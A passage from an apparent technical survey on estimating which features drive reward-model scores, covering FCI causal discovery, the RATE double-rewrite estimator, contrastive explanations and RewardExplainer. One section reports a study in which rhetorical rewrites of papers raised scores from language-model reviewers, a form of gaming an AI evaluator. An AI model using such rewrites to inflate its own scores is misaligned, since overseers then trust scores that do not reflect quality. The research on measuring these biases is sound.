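3. It is independent of the score once the analyst controls for the feature.

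FCI also has rules for more complicated patterns, but they all need at least one variable with no line to the score. If every variable in the table has such a line, FCI cannot determine whether any of these lines should be → or ↔. Replacing every arrow from a feature into the score with ↔ gives a graph that implies the same independences. No feature is independent of the score in either graph, and because the score has no effects, the change does not alter which features are independent of one another. No amount of data on these variables can therefore distinguish the two graphs.

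This is probably common with reward models, because people list features they expect to affect the score. A list of length, correctness, politeness and formatting might consist entirely of direct causes. PC or a regression would then draw an arrow from each one, on the assumption that nothing is missing. FCI would return Z o→ S for all four.

Even a length instruction may not help if length affects the score and the two also share a hidden cause. Take the reward model that responds to both features, with $S = D + 0.6L + \text{noise}$, and suppose again that detail is missing from the table. The instruction correlates with the score, and still does among responses of equal length, because of the hidden influence of detail. All three lines therefore remain, and FCI returns L o→ S. This is correct, but the analyst can't tell from it whether padding a response would raise its score.

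An analyst who assumes that the instruction affects the score only through length can use the instruction as an instrumental variable and recover the true effect of length, 0.6. FCI is meant to learn from the data what the analyst assumes here, so it needs a weaker assumption but often gives no answer.

### Why prompt properties are doubtful candidates

A property of the prompt can fail the third condition if used as the extra variable, because the reward model reads the prompt as well as the response. The prompt comes before the response and influences it. For example, requests for an explanation lead to longer answers than quick factual questions do. But the reward model may also give higher scores to answers to one type of prompt whatever their length, in which case the type of prompt affects the score directly.

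Subtracting each prompt's average doesn't help either, because it removes the prompt's properties from the data. The extra variable must influence the writer without being an input to the reward model. One example is a hidden instruction, which an analyst can assign at random.

Such an instruction can still fail, because a writer told to "write at length" will probably add detail as well as words. Suppose that in case A, one unit of the instruction also raises detail by 0.6. Length still has no effect on the score, and detail is still missing from the table. The instruction and the score now correlate at 0.42, but among responses of equal length the correlation is only −0.06. At a given length, a stronger instruction goes with less detail in the original case A, but the instruction now also adds detail directly, and the two influences nearly cancel. With 500 responses, a test fails to detect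 a correlation of −0.06 about 70% of the time, and FCI then wrongly returns L → S.

The analyst should check which features an instruction changes besides the target feature. Ideally there are none, but the analyst cannot confirm this by checking only a short list of features.

### The original proposal: explaining image classifiers

Sani and colleagues proposed using FCI to explain the predictions of a trained model. The analyst collects the model's predictions for a set of inputs that people have labelled with meaningful features. FCI then learns a graph over the features and the prediction, with the constraint that the prediction cannot cause any feature. The method needs no access to the model beyond its outputs, so it could also work for a reward model whose weights are not public.

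They first tried the method on artificial images. Each image could contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, a circle and a rectangle, along with random noise. Only vertical bars and circles made a positive label more likely. Circles and horizontal bars made rectangles more likely, and a hidden random number made horizontal bars more common and vertical bars rarer.

Sani and colleagues generated 5,000 images and trained a neural network to predict the label from the pixels. The network was right on 81% of 2,000 new images. They then left the circle out of the feature list to simulate an unrecorded feature, and ran FCI on the other three shapes and the network's predictions.

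FCI correctly inferred that rectangles and the prediction shared an unmeasured common cause; the circle affects both. It could infer this from the horizontal bar, which was related to rectangles but, by the simulation's equations, independent of the label given the vertical bar. Rectangles therefore had to be a collider. The same reasoning gives L ↔ S in case A.

FCI marked the vertical bar only as a possible cause of the prediction. The horizontal bar becomes independent of the label after controlling for the vertical bar, so the vertical bar must cause either the label or the horizontal bar, but the table doesn't show which. The vertical bar was the true cause among the listed features, yet it did not get a definite arrow even in a simulation built to illustrate the method.

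The known truth in this simulation also concerns the labels, not the network. Because the network was accurate, Sani and colleagues hoped it followed the same rules as the labels. They did not test this directly by adding or removing shapes to see whether its predictions changed.

### Birds and X-rays

The next experiment used bird photographs from a public dataset in which people had labeled each bird with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Sani and colleagues merged the species into nine groups and the attributes into 26 broader features. They trained a network on part of a set of 3,538 images, and it identified the correct group for 86.57% of the test images.

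They ran FCI on 50 bootstrap samples and counted how often each feature was a cause or a possible cause of the prediction. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were counted most often. They were less confident about the other features, though they considered throat colour a possible cause. The count combines definite causes (Z → S) with possible ones (Z o→ S), so a high frequency shows that FCI rarely ruled out the feature, but not that it often identified the feature as a definite cause.

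The other experiment examined a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays with 74.55% accuracy. The data were 239 images, 120 from patients with pneumonia and 119 from controls, and seven findings from the radiologists' reports. Over 100 bootstrap samples, atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung), infiltration and effusion (a build-up of fluid) were the stable causes or possible causes. Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

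The choice of controls weakens this result. Every control image came from a report with no findings, so all seven features were absent from the controls by design, and any image with one of them was a pneumonia case. The features would therefore correlate with the prediction even if the network relied on some other difference between the two groups, such as how the hospital took the images. FCI can in principle mark such a relation with ↔, but with 239 images its tests would miss many weak associations.

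### Comparison with LIME and SHAP

Sani and colleagues also applied LIME and SHAP to the two networks. Both tools highlighted regions of the image, such as the body of the bird or large parts of the lung. Wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels, so a reader cannot tell from a highlighted wing which of them mattered. The researchers concluded that both tools were "largely uninformative" for their purpose.

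Most of this difference comes from the methods' inputs. LIME and SHAP worked with pixels, while FCI worked with features that people had named and recorded. LIME or SHAP could have explained a surrogate model fitted to the same 26 features, and would then have given wing shape and wing pattern separate values. Comparing the methods on the same features would show whether FCI's independence tests add anything to a regression or to Shapley values. For reward models, it would be a similar mistake to compare a graph over length and politeness with LIME scores for individual words.

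Sani and colleagues call their assessment of the results subjective and say they have no expertise in birds or lung disease. They could not measure the accuracy of the graphs because the true causes of a real network's predictions are unknown. They also warn that the data may fail to rule out hidden common causes anywhere, in which case the analysis supports only negative conclusions, such as that the chosen features are not rich enough to identify the causes. They suggest testing a graph by editing the inputs realistically and checking whether the predictions change as the graph implies. They expected this to become feasible for images and texts as generative models improved.

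### Later work on explaining models

*Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (2022) also learns a graph over a classifier's features and predictions. It learns only the part of the graph around the prediction, which takes less effort and, the paper argues, is more reliable than learning the whole graph. But its graphs have only arrows and undirected lines, so they cannot show a hidden common cause.

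*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) uses FCI as the first stage of a longer procedure. The researchers divide each feature into categories, such as ages below and above 6.5 years, and give each category its own yes-or-no variable. Each of a feature's variables can be worked out from the rest, since a person in none of the other categories must be in the remaining one. The researchers therefore run FCI twice, leaving out the first category of each feature in one run and the last in the other. In both runs, they require the outcome to have no effects. They then merge the two graphs, keeping an arrow if it appears in more runs than its reverse.

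The second stage turns the merged graph into a debate. Each category becomes an argument that supports the variables it points to when the correlation is positive and attacks them when the correlation is negative. Rules from argumentation theory then select groups of arguments that do not attack one another and can counter attacks from outside the group. For Titanic passengers, one group combined being male, third class and a low fare with death, and another combined being female, first class and a higher fare with survival. Both groups also included being younger than 6.5, so that argument did not help explain why the outcomes differed.

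Salgado and colleagues present this as a way to explain a model's predictions, but the outcome in their graphs appears to be the one recorded in the dataset, such as whether a Titanic passenger survived. A graph like this describes the data, and a model trained on that data could rely on different features. To explain a reward model, the analyst would have to use its scores as the outcome, not the human preferences it learned from.

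The merging step also discards FCI's main advantage over PC. It compares only the two possible directions of an arrow, so FCI's marks for hidden common causes don't affect the final explanation. Salgado and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes, such as wealth or social position on the Titanic, are plausible in their data, and they describe their explanations as hypotheses. The method also uses simple correlations to decide what supports what, which is a problem because confounding can give a correlation the opposite sign from the causal effect.

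### Graphs of a language-model judge

Researchers studying reward models usually draw the causal graph by hand. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), for example, starts from a diagram in which length is a confounding factor in preference data, and designs a training method to remove the influence of length. The method assumes the diagram is correct and does not test it.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, by Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), is the closest attempt to learn a graph for a model that evaluates text. They studied three language models on three tasks, including choosing the better of two answers to a question from Reddit. They used the σ-CG algorithm instead of FCI because σ-CG allows variables to cause each other in a loop and works with categorical variables. As with FCI for a reward model, they did not allow the model's choice to cause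 any other variable in the graph.

For each question, the language model proposed concepts, such as clarity or practicality, and judged which answer each concept favoured. The researchers then had it write many variations of the answers to get enough data. They built a separate graph for each question because the reasons for preferring an answer about food may have little to do with the reasons for preferring an answer about programming.

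To evaluate the graphs, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues predicted the model's choice from its direct causes in the graph and compared this with predictions from other sets of concepts. The direct causes did better on average for all three models:

| Model | Accuracy using the graph's direct causes | Average accuracy using other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 79% | 74% |
| gpt-OSS-20b | 83% | 78% |
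| Qwen3-14B | 64% | 62% |

Concepts that predict the score well may not cause it. In case A without detail, for example, length predicts the score but has no effect on it. The comparison also left out every set that added other concepts to the graph's direct causes. A graph with an arrow from every concept would therefore be compared only with smaller sets, and would probably do well even if many of its arrows were false.

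Using the model's own labels to measure the concepts creates a further difficulty. Each label records the model's judgement of which answer a concept favours, not a property of the text that someone else could check. If the model prefers an answer for an unrelated reason, it may also label that answer as clearer. The preference would then cause the label, but the researchers' constraint forbids an arrow in that direction, so the graph could show clarity as a cause of the preference. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the model's labels may carry through to the graph and recommend checks by people or other models. With a reward model, the analyst can avoid this problem by measuring the features with a program or a separate labeller that never receives the score.

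## Measuring one feature's effect by rewriting responses

FCI often cannot determine whether a feature affects the score, because the writer's habits have already linked the features in the responses it analyzes. An analyst can avoid this problem by editing the responses and scoring them again. Language models can now make the edits cheaply.

A reward model is unusually easy to experiment on. In a medical trial, each patient either takes the drug or does not, so nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. A fixed reward model can score any text at any time, and scoring one version of a response doesn't change the score of another. An analyst can therefore observe both outcomes by scoring a response and a version of it that differs only in the feature of interest, though writing that version is the hard part.

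Editing a response also holds constant every feature the editor leaves unchanged, including features that nobody thought to list. PC and regression can account for those features only if they are in the table.

Comparing two versions of the same response also removes much of the noise. Suppose 400 responses have scores with a variance of 2, as in cases A and B, and half the responses are long. The difference in average score between long and short responses then has a standard error of 0.14. If the analyst instead changes the length of every response, and the change in score has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average change has a standard error of 0.025.

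### The average treatment effect

Reber and colleagues treat the feature as a yes-or-no variable $W$, where 1 means that the response has the feature. Each response has two potential versions, $Y(1)$ with the feature and $Y(0)$ without it, which are identical in every other way. The **average treatment effect** (ATE) is the mean difference between their scores:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0))\big].$$

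This is a direct effect, because everything except the target feature stays the same. For example, if the feature is supporting detail, the two versions must have the same length.

There are separate versions of this average for responses that already have the feature (the effect on the treated, or ATT) and for those that lack it (the effect on the untreated, or ATU):

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1\big],$$

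$$\text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(X,Y(1)) - r(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0\big].$$

Suppose three quarters of the responses are short and would gain 1.0 point if lengthened, while the rest are long and would lose 0.2 points if shortened. The ATU is then 1.0, the ATT is 0.2, and the ATE is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. The ATU measures how much a policy would gain by lengthening its short answers, and the ATT measures how much length adds to the scores of its long ones.

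### Three estimators

The **naive estimator** makes no edits. It subtracts the average score of the $n_0$ responses without the feature from the average score of the $n_1$ responses with it:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} r(x_i,y_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} r(x_i,y_i).$$

This is an association, and anything that tends to accompany the feature will distort it.

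The **single-rewrite estimator** compares each response with an edited copy. Write $y_i'$ for the result of asking a language model to rewrite $y_i$ so that the feature switches to its opposite value and nothing else changes. The estimated effect for response $i$ is

$$\tilde{\delta}_i = (2w_i - 1)\,\big[r(x_i,y_i) - r(x_i,y_i')\big].$$

The factor $2w_i - 1$ is 1 for a response that has the feature and −1 for one that lacks it, so the result is always the score with the feature minus the score without it.

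However, a language model asked to change one feature also tends to correct spelling, tidy the formatting and smooth the wording, even when the instructions forbid it. The single-rewrite estimator therefore compares a polished text with an unpolished one.

The **double-rewrite estimator**, which Reber and colleagues call RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), rewrites the rewrite back to the original value of the feature. It then compares the two rewrites and does not use the original's score. If $y_i''$ is the second rewrite, the estimated effect is

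$$\delta_i = (2w_i - 1)\,\big[r(x_i,y_i'') - r(x_i,y_i')\big].$$

Averaging $\delta_i$ over the responses that originally had the feature estimates the ATT. Averaging over those that originally lacked it estimates the ATU, and averaging over all responses estimates the ATE.

As an example, suppose a reward model starts from 2 points, adds 1 point for a friendly tone and subtracts 0.5 points for typos. Every original response contains typos, and the rewriter always fixes them. The scores are then as follows:

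| | Friendly response | Unfriendly response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Rewritten to the opposite tone | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Rewritten back | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Single-rewrite estimate | 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5 | 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Double-rewrite estimate | 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 | 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0 |

When the original response is friendly, the single rewrite adds the 0.5 points for fixing typos to the unfriendly version. Otherwise, it adds them to the friendly version. Its estimate of the effect of friendliness is therefore 0.5 too low for friendly originals and 0.5 too high for the rest. These errors cancel in the ATE if the two groups are the same size, but if nine tenths of the responses are friendly, the single-rewrite ATE is 0.6. The double rewrite gives the correct effect of 1.0 for both groups because both texts it compares are free of typos.

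The naive estimator would also be right in this example, since friendly and unfriendly responses contain the same typos. If only the friendly responses had typos, the naive estimate would be 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5. If the two groups were also the same size, the single-rewrite ATE would be 0.75, and the double rewrite would still give 1.0.

### When the errors cancel

RATE depends on two assumptions. To state them, Reber and colleagues divide the properties of a response into the target feature $W$, the properties $Z$ that rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and the properties $\xi$ that it may change (such as typos).

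The assumption about the rewriter is that the off-target properties after a rewrite come from the same distribution whichever way the rewrite goes. The rewriter may fix typos every time or only sometimes, as long as it is no more likely to fix them when adding the feature than when removing it. The assumption about the reward model is that off-target properties make a separate contribution to the score:

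$$r(X,Y) = r_{W,Z}(X,W,Z) + r_{\xi}(X,\xi).$$

Take a response that has the feature, and let $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ be its off-target properties after the first and second rewrites. The double-rewrite difference is

$$\big[r_{W,Z}(X,1,Z) + r_{\xi}(X,\xi'')\big] - \big[r_{W,Z}(X,0,Z) + r_{\xi}(X,\xi')\big].$$

Since $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ have the same distribution, their contributions cancel on average, leaving $r_{W,Z}(X,1,Z) - r_{W,Z}(X,0,Z)$, the effect of the feature on this response. The same argument works for responses without the feature.

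It follows that if both assumptions hold, the scores are bounded, and the responses are a random sample that can include responses with and without the feature, then RATE's estimates of the ATE, ATT and ATU are correct on average. Their typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of responses halves it. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient, and the theorem as proof that imperfect rewrites can give a valid estimate in at least some situations.

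Additivity fails when an off-target property changes the effect of the feature. Suppose friendliness adds 1.0 point to clean text, and typos lower the score of a friendly response by 0.5 points but don't affect an unfriendly one. Making a response with typos friendlier without fixing them then adds only 0.5. RATE's estimate is still 1.0, because it compares two clean texts. In such cases, RATE measures the effect in text that reads like the rewriter's own.

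The assumption about the rewriter can fail if the second rewrite fixes a flaw that the first one left in. One of the paper's published samples, an answer about why shaking one's limbs after stretching feels good, contains a leftover web-link placeholder. GPT-4o keeps the placeholder when it lengthens the answer but drops it when it shortens that version again. The reward model ArmoRM scores the three texts at 0.113, 0.127 and 0.138. The single rewrite suggests that length raises the score by 0.013, while the double rewrite suggests that it lowers the score by 0.011. Neither comparison isolates length, because both rewrites also changed the wording and the second removed the placeholder. Such errors may average out over many responses, but only if they are equally common in both directions.

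### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues first tested the method on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with the reward model FsfairX. In one example, a review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o reworded the opening to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When the review was rewritten again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. The estimated effect of starting with a vowel is −2.0 if the original is compared with the first rewrite, but zero if the two rewrites are compared.

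Across the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos. RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

The next test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of length. The classifier's score should depend on whether a review is positive and very little on its length. The researchers selected reviews so that the association between length and positive sentiment ranged from none to perfect, while keeping the sample size constant. (They give it as 9,374, but the counts they list after removing texts that were too long for the classifier add up to about 9,148.) As the association grew, the naive estimate rose sharply. Both rewrite estimates were close to zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the association grew, while RATE's did not.

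The researchers tested helpfulness, a feature that should affect scores, on 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset. They measured its effect on ArmoRM's scores while making helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate rose, although the reward model had not changed. Both rewrite estimates stayed much closer to constant, and RATE's estimate changed the least.

These tests are good evidence that RATE is robust to confounding in the sample. They are weaker evidence that its estimates are correct, because an estimator with a constant error would also produce flat results. They were also unlikely to expose a rewriter whose off-target changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, because changing the first letter of a review requires changing only a few words, and if lengthening a review added detail, a sentiment classifier's score would probably change little.

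### Results for real reward models

Reber and colleagues then compared the naive estimates with RATE's for several reward models that did well on the RewardBench test set. They divided each effect by the standard deviation of the scores to make the models comparable. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They conclude that the "length bias" attributed to these models may be mostly an artifact of naive evaluation.

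The company NCSOFT trained a reward model to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. The correction looks large by the naive estimate, but by RATE's estimate FsfairX had less length bias to correct, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

These results cover a few models and particular datasets, so they don't show that reward models in general ignore length. When Fein and colleagues padded answers to maths questions, some reward models changed their choices. A reward model can also reward length for one kind of prompt and penalise it for another, which makes the average effect small.

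Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review. Most of the work is in writing the instructions. When a response was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it, so the researchers had to add an instruction not to. Some features also do not apply to every response. For example, a neutral question about whether someone wanted to fold clothes to the same size or perfectly square had no sentiment to reverse. After two rewrites, it included the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square".

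### When the error depends on the direction

The typo example works because the rewriter fixes typos whether it is adding the feature or removing it. Many other off-target changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, a model will often add detail when it lengthens a response and remove detail when it shortens one.

Take case A, where the score equals the amount of detail plus noise and length has no effect. Suppose "make it longer" adds one unit of length and 0.5 units of detail, and "make it shorter" removes the same amounts. For a short and a long response that both start with a score of 0, the results are:

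| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 |
| After the first rewrite | 0.5 (longer) | −0.5 (shorter) |
| After the second rewrite | 0 (shorter) | 0 (longer) |
| Double-rewrite estimate | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 |

RATE estimates that length has an effect of 0.5 points, although its true effect is zero. In case B, where the score depends only on length, the same rewrites give the correct effect of 0.6. With a little noise, an analyst could not tell the two reward models apart, even after running an experiment.

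If the assumption about additivity holds but the one about the rewriter does not, the double rewrite estimates

$$\text{effect} + \mathbb{E}[r_{\xi}(X,\xi_1)] - \mathbb{E}[r_{\xi}(X,\xi_0)],$$

where $\xi_1$ stands for the off-target properties after a rewrite that adds the feature, and $\xi_0$ for those after a rewrite that removes it. Fixing typos raises both expectations equally. Adding and removing detail moves them apart. More responses only make the estimate more precise around the wrong value.

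Comparing the original scores with the scores after a second rewrite does not detect this error either. Reber and colleagues point out that if a rewrite changed only the target feature, rewriting it back would restore the original scores, so a shift in the scores shows that something else has changed. But in the table above, the second rewrite restores the original scores exactly, because it undoes the off-target change along with the target one. The check detects errors that accumulate over the two rewrites, such as fixed typos, and RATE already corrects most of these.

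It is unclear whether this raised or lowered the published estimates for length. If GPT-4o added useful detail to the longer versions, RATE would have overestimated the effect of length, which would strengthen the conclusion that the effect is small. RATE would have underestimated the effect if GPT-4o instead added repetition that lowered the reward models' scores. An analyst can check for either problem by measuring detail and repetition in the rewrites, and can correct for measured off-target changes by using several rewriting instructions.

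Some rewrites cannot be reversed. In one of the paper's samples, the original response says a conversation was mainly about treatments for anxiety, specifically medication. GPT-4o's unhelpful version is "There are pills and talking." When asked to make that helpful again, GPT-4o requested more details because the first rewrite had removed the information. ArmoRM scored the original 0.164, the unhelpful version 0.047 and the second rewrite 0.040. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.117 using the single rewrite and −0.007 using the double rewrite. The double-rewrite estimate is clearly worse in this case, since the response it treats as helpful is not. The analyst should confirm that the second rewrite restored the feature before trusting an average.

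### Edits that try to hold the content fixed

One way to address this problem is to ask for a narrower edit. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) argue that changing the length of an ordinary response usually changes its content, and vice versa. They told GPT-4o mini to change length only by adding or removing filler, repeating or cutting redundant sentences, paraphrasing, or changing the format. A separate classifier then checked that the meaning had not changed. In case A, a successful edit of this kind would leave the score unchanged, giving the correct effect of zero.

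The researchers used the edits to look for pairs in which a reward model's preference depended on length. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of its edited comparisons reversed the preference, which happened in 47% of 49,861 pairs. This figure doesn't estimate how common length bias is overall, because they had kept only pairs whose preferred response was longer. The classifier also rejected less than 1% of the length edits, so either GPT-4o mini was very good at preserving meaning or the check was lenient. Filler may also lower a score because it is filler, rather than because it adds length, and an experiment that added useful sentences would not show that effect.

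Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem when training reward models in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They had a language model improve or worsen one aspect of an answer at a time, such as its factual accuracy, but acknowledge that these edits may also change properties like length. To compensate, they also paired the two versions with an unrelated question and trained the reward model to treat them as a tie. This teaches a new reward model to ignore the edits' side effects, but doesn't measure how an existing one responds to them.

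### Rewriting the same original in both directions

Another design avoids the second rewrite, where further changes can build up. The analyst makes two copies of each original, one with more of the feature and one with less, and compares the copies. Each copy has gone through the rewriter once, so any change the rewriter makes every time cancels out.

Li, Wang and colleagues applied this design to language models that review scientific papers in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026). They took 120 submissions to a machine learning conference and had two language models rewrite each paper in opposite directions on six features, such as how strongly it stresses its evidence. Five other model configurations then reviewed the rewritten papers. Like reward models, these reviewers turn a text into a score.

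For some features, rewriting in either direction raised the average score. Making a paper's contributions more prominent added 0.19 points, and making them less prominent added 0.05. A researcher who tested only the second change would have concluded that reviewers prefer less prominent contributions, but the more prominent version scored 0.14 points higher than the less prominent one. For emphasis on evidence, the two changes moved the score in opposite directions, by +0.29 and −0.30, a difference of 0.59.

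The size of the difference also depended on the rewriter. Under the standard review instructions, stressing the evidence more instead of less raised the score by 0.30 points when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting and by 0.63 when Claude Opus 4.8 did. The papers, reviewers and requested features were the same. Opus may have changed the emphasis more, or it may have changed other things too. An estimated effect for a reward model likewise depends on how much the rewriter changes the feature, so the analyst should report which model made the edits.

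Like RATE, this design fails when the off-target changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. With the rewrites in case A, a longer copy would have 0.5 units more detail than the original and a shorter copy 0.5 units less, so comparing the two copies would show a false effect of 1.0 for a two-unit change in length.

### Contrastive explanations

Rewriting can also explain why a reward model preferred one particular response to another. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) started with two responses to the same prompt, one of which a reward model had scored higher. GPT-4o made the higher-scoring response worse, or the lower-scoring one better, on one of 15 preset features such as clarity or harmlessness. To keep each edit small, it first picked out the words relevant to the feature, then made changes around them. An edit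 that reverses the reward model's preference is a **counterfactual**, and one that does not is a **semifactual**.

The method produced counterfactuals for both responses in 80% of comparisons from a helpfulness dataset, 69% from a harmlessness dataset, and only 33% from a dataset with much longer responses. Two simpler editing methods did so in at most 26% of comparisons on any dataset.

Jiang and colleagues then counted how often an edit to each feature reversed the preference. Only one of the three small reward models they studied had been trained on the harmlessness data. On that dataset, making a preferred response more harmful was among the edits most likely to reverse that model's choice, which is some evidence that the method works. The method also revealed behaviour that nobody was looking for. In an example about betting on dog fights, the same model scored a refusal higher after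 GPT-4o had made it disrespectful to the user.

The share of reversed preferences depends on the original gap between the two scores as well as on the edit's effect, so it is not an average treatment effect. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 1 point reverses the preference when the gap is 0.5 but not when it is 2. A feature can therefore seem more important in one dataset because the scores in each pair are closer together. However, the measure does not depend on the scale of the scores, so multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would not change it.

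The semifactual category also doesn't separate edits that moved the score in the expected direction without reversing the preference from edits that moved it in the opposite direction, as the researchers acknowledge. The method compares each edited response with an original, so it doesn't correct for the effect of rewriting itself on the score.

### RewardExplainer's add-and-remove test

He and colleagues criticise both RATE and contrastive explanations for starting from preset features, which may be too coarse to describe what a reward model responds to, and for needing new rewrites to explain each new example. Their system, RewardExplainer, is a language model that reads a pair of scored responses and writes its own short explanations, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". The criticism matters most when the aim is to find a feature. An analyst who already has an arrow from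 length to score and wants to know its size needs a preset feature.

The system learns from a test of its own explanations. An explanation names a behaviour that supposedly earned one response its higher score, and the test has these steps:

1. A language model checks whether the behaviour is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and absent or much weaker in the lower-scoring one. If not, it discards the explanation.
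2. A rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response. The score should rise.
3. A rewriter removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response. The score should fall.

An explanation passes if both scores move in the expected direction, by any amount. He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then to prefer passing explanations to failing ones.

They evaluated it on 300 new pairs with three explanations for each. For contrastive explanations, GPT-4o chose three of the 15 preset features per pair. The table shows how many passed in both directions:

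| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o's explanations | Trained Qwen3-4B explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 43% |

Training clearly helped, since the explainer did better than GPT-4o, a much larger model, for all three reward models. But the percentages are hard to interpret because the test is easy to pass. If a behaviour had no effect, incidental changes in wording would decide the result, and about half of the edits would move the score the right way by chance. About a quarter would do so in both directions if the two results were independent. The training also rewarded explanations that a rewriter could turn into a successful edit, so part of the gain may come from choosing behaviours that are easy to add and remove.

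Requiring that adding a behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score gives some protection against the problem that RATE corrects. If every rewrite raised the score by 0.5 points, adding a useless behaviour would seem to help, but removing it would raise the score too, so the explanation would fail. The requirement gives no such protection when the rewriter's unintended change reverses along with the intended one. In case B, where the reward model responds only to length, "includes supporting detail" would pass easily if adding detail lengthens the response and removing it shortens it.

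One of the paper's examples has this weakness. The prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. The higher-scoring response works through several steps to reach 24, while the lower-scoring one states only that the answer is 4. The explanation "provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process" passed the test, with the score rising by 1.3 points when the rewriter added steps and falling by 3.6 when it removed them. The reward model evidently preferred a wrong answer with working to a wrong answer without it. But adding or removing steps also changes the response's length and layout, so the test can't separate their effects from that of the reasoning.

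A failed test shows that one particular edit did not change the score as the explanation predicted. This is a real shortcoming in an explanation of that pair, but it doesn't show that the reward model ignores the behaviour. There are several other ways to fail:

- The rewriter's other changes may outweigh the effect. If a behaviour is worth 0.3 points and every rewrite gains 0.5 from polishing, removing the behaviour raises the score by 0.2.
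- The behaviour may matter only in some contexts. Adding a second example to a response may earn nothing when the first was enough, even if removing the only example from another response would cost a point.
- The rewriter may not have managed the edit. The instructions allow it to give up when no small change would work.
- The explanation may have failed before anyone rewrote anything. Most of the published pass rates fit a total of about 900, which is the number of explanations generated, so those discarded in the first step may count as failures.

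An analyst can separate these possibilities by repeating the edit on many responses and comparing the score changes. If the average change is close to zero with a narrow margin of error, and people confirm that the edits added or removed the intended behaviour, the behaviour probably has little overall effect on the reward model's scores. If the changes are large but differ in sign, the effect depends on the rest of the response, and an average would hide this.

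## Learning and testing a graph with randomized rewrites

RATE cancels changes that a rewriter makes both when lengthening and when shortening a response, but not detail that it adds in the first case and removes in the second. The analyst may be unable to prevent this, but can remeasure every feature after the rewrite and use several instructions that change the features in different proportions. These data are enough to separate the effect of length from that of detail, and can also be used to resolve arrows that FCI leaves undecided and to test a graph learned from unedited responses. Sani and colleagues, who learned their graphs from unedited images, note that simulated interventions could be even more informative and that their approach would also work on a mixture of edited and unedited data.

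### Adding the instruction to the graph

Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, set out a general way to combine data from different conditions. They put all the data in one table, add columns that record the condition, and run an ordinary causal discovery algorithm on the whole table. For a reward model, the conditions are rewriting instructions:

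1. Take responses that played no part in choosing the features.
2. For each response, draw an instruction at random, such as "make this longer", "add supporting detail" or "reword this and change nothing else".
3. Have a language model carry out the instruction.
4. Measure every feature of the rewrite, and score it.
5. Add a yes-or-no column for each instruction, and run FCI on the combined table.

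The neutral instruction needs no column, because it is the case in which all the others are "no".

Pooling the rewrites across instructions matters because the main evidence is the association between the instruction and the other variables. The instruction is constant within each group of rewrites, so analyzing each group separately would discard that evidence.

Joint Causal Inference has three optional assumptions about the added columns. Two of them are that nothing in the system under study, here the features and the score, causes the columns, and that the columns share no hidden common cause with the features or the score. A random draw before the rewrite should guarantee both, but only if the columns record everything that differs between the conditions. In an example from Mooij and colleagues, a coin flip decides whether a plant gets sugar dissolved in water or nothing. An analyst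 who records only the sugar will conclude that sugar makes plants grow, even if the water caused all the growth.

An analyst who compares lengthened responses with unedited ones makes the same mistake, because the rewriter also fixes typos and smooths the wording. The neutral instruction serves as the control, like the plain water. If a different language model carries out each instruction, the models' writing styles add another unrecorded difference, so the analyst should assign the model at random too.

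The remaining assumption is for convenience and lets the algorithm treat the instruction columns as related to one another without working out why. This suits a design with one instruction per response, since a response that got "make this longer" did not get "add supporting detail". According to *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020), when all three assumptions hold and the graph has no loops, the version of FCI for such tables finds everything that the independences imply. The analyst need not know which features an instruction changes, because the algorithm can learn this from the data.

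### How an instruction makes an arrow definite

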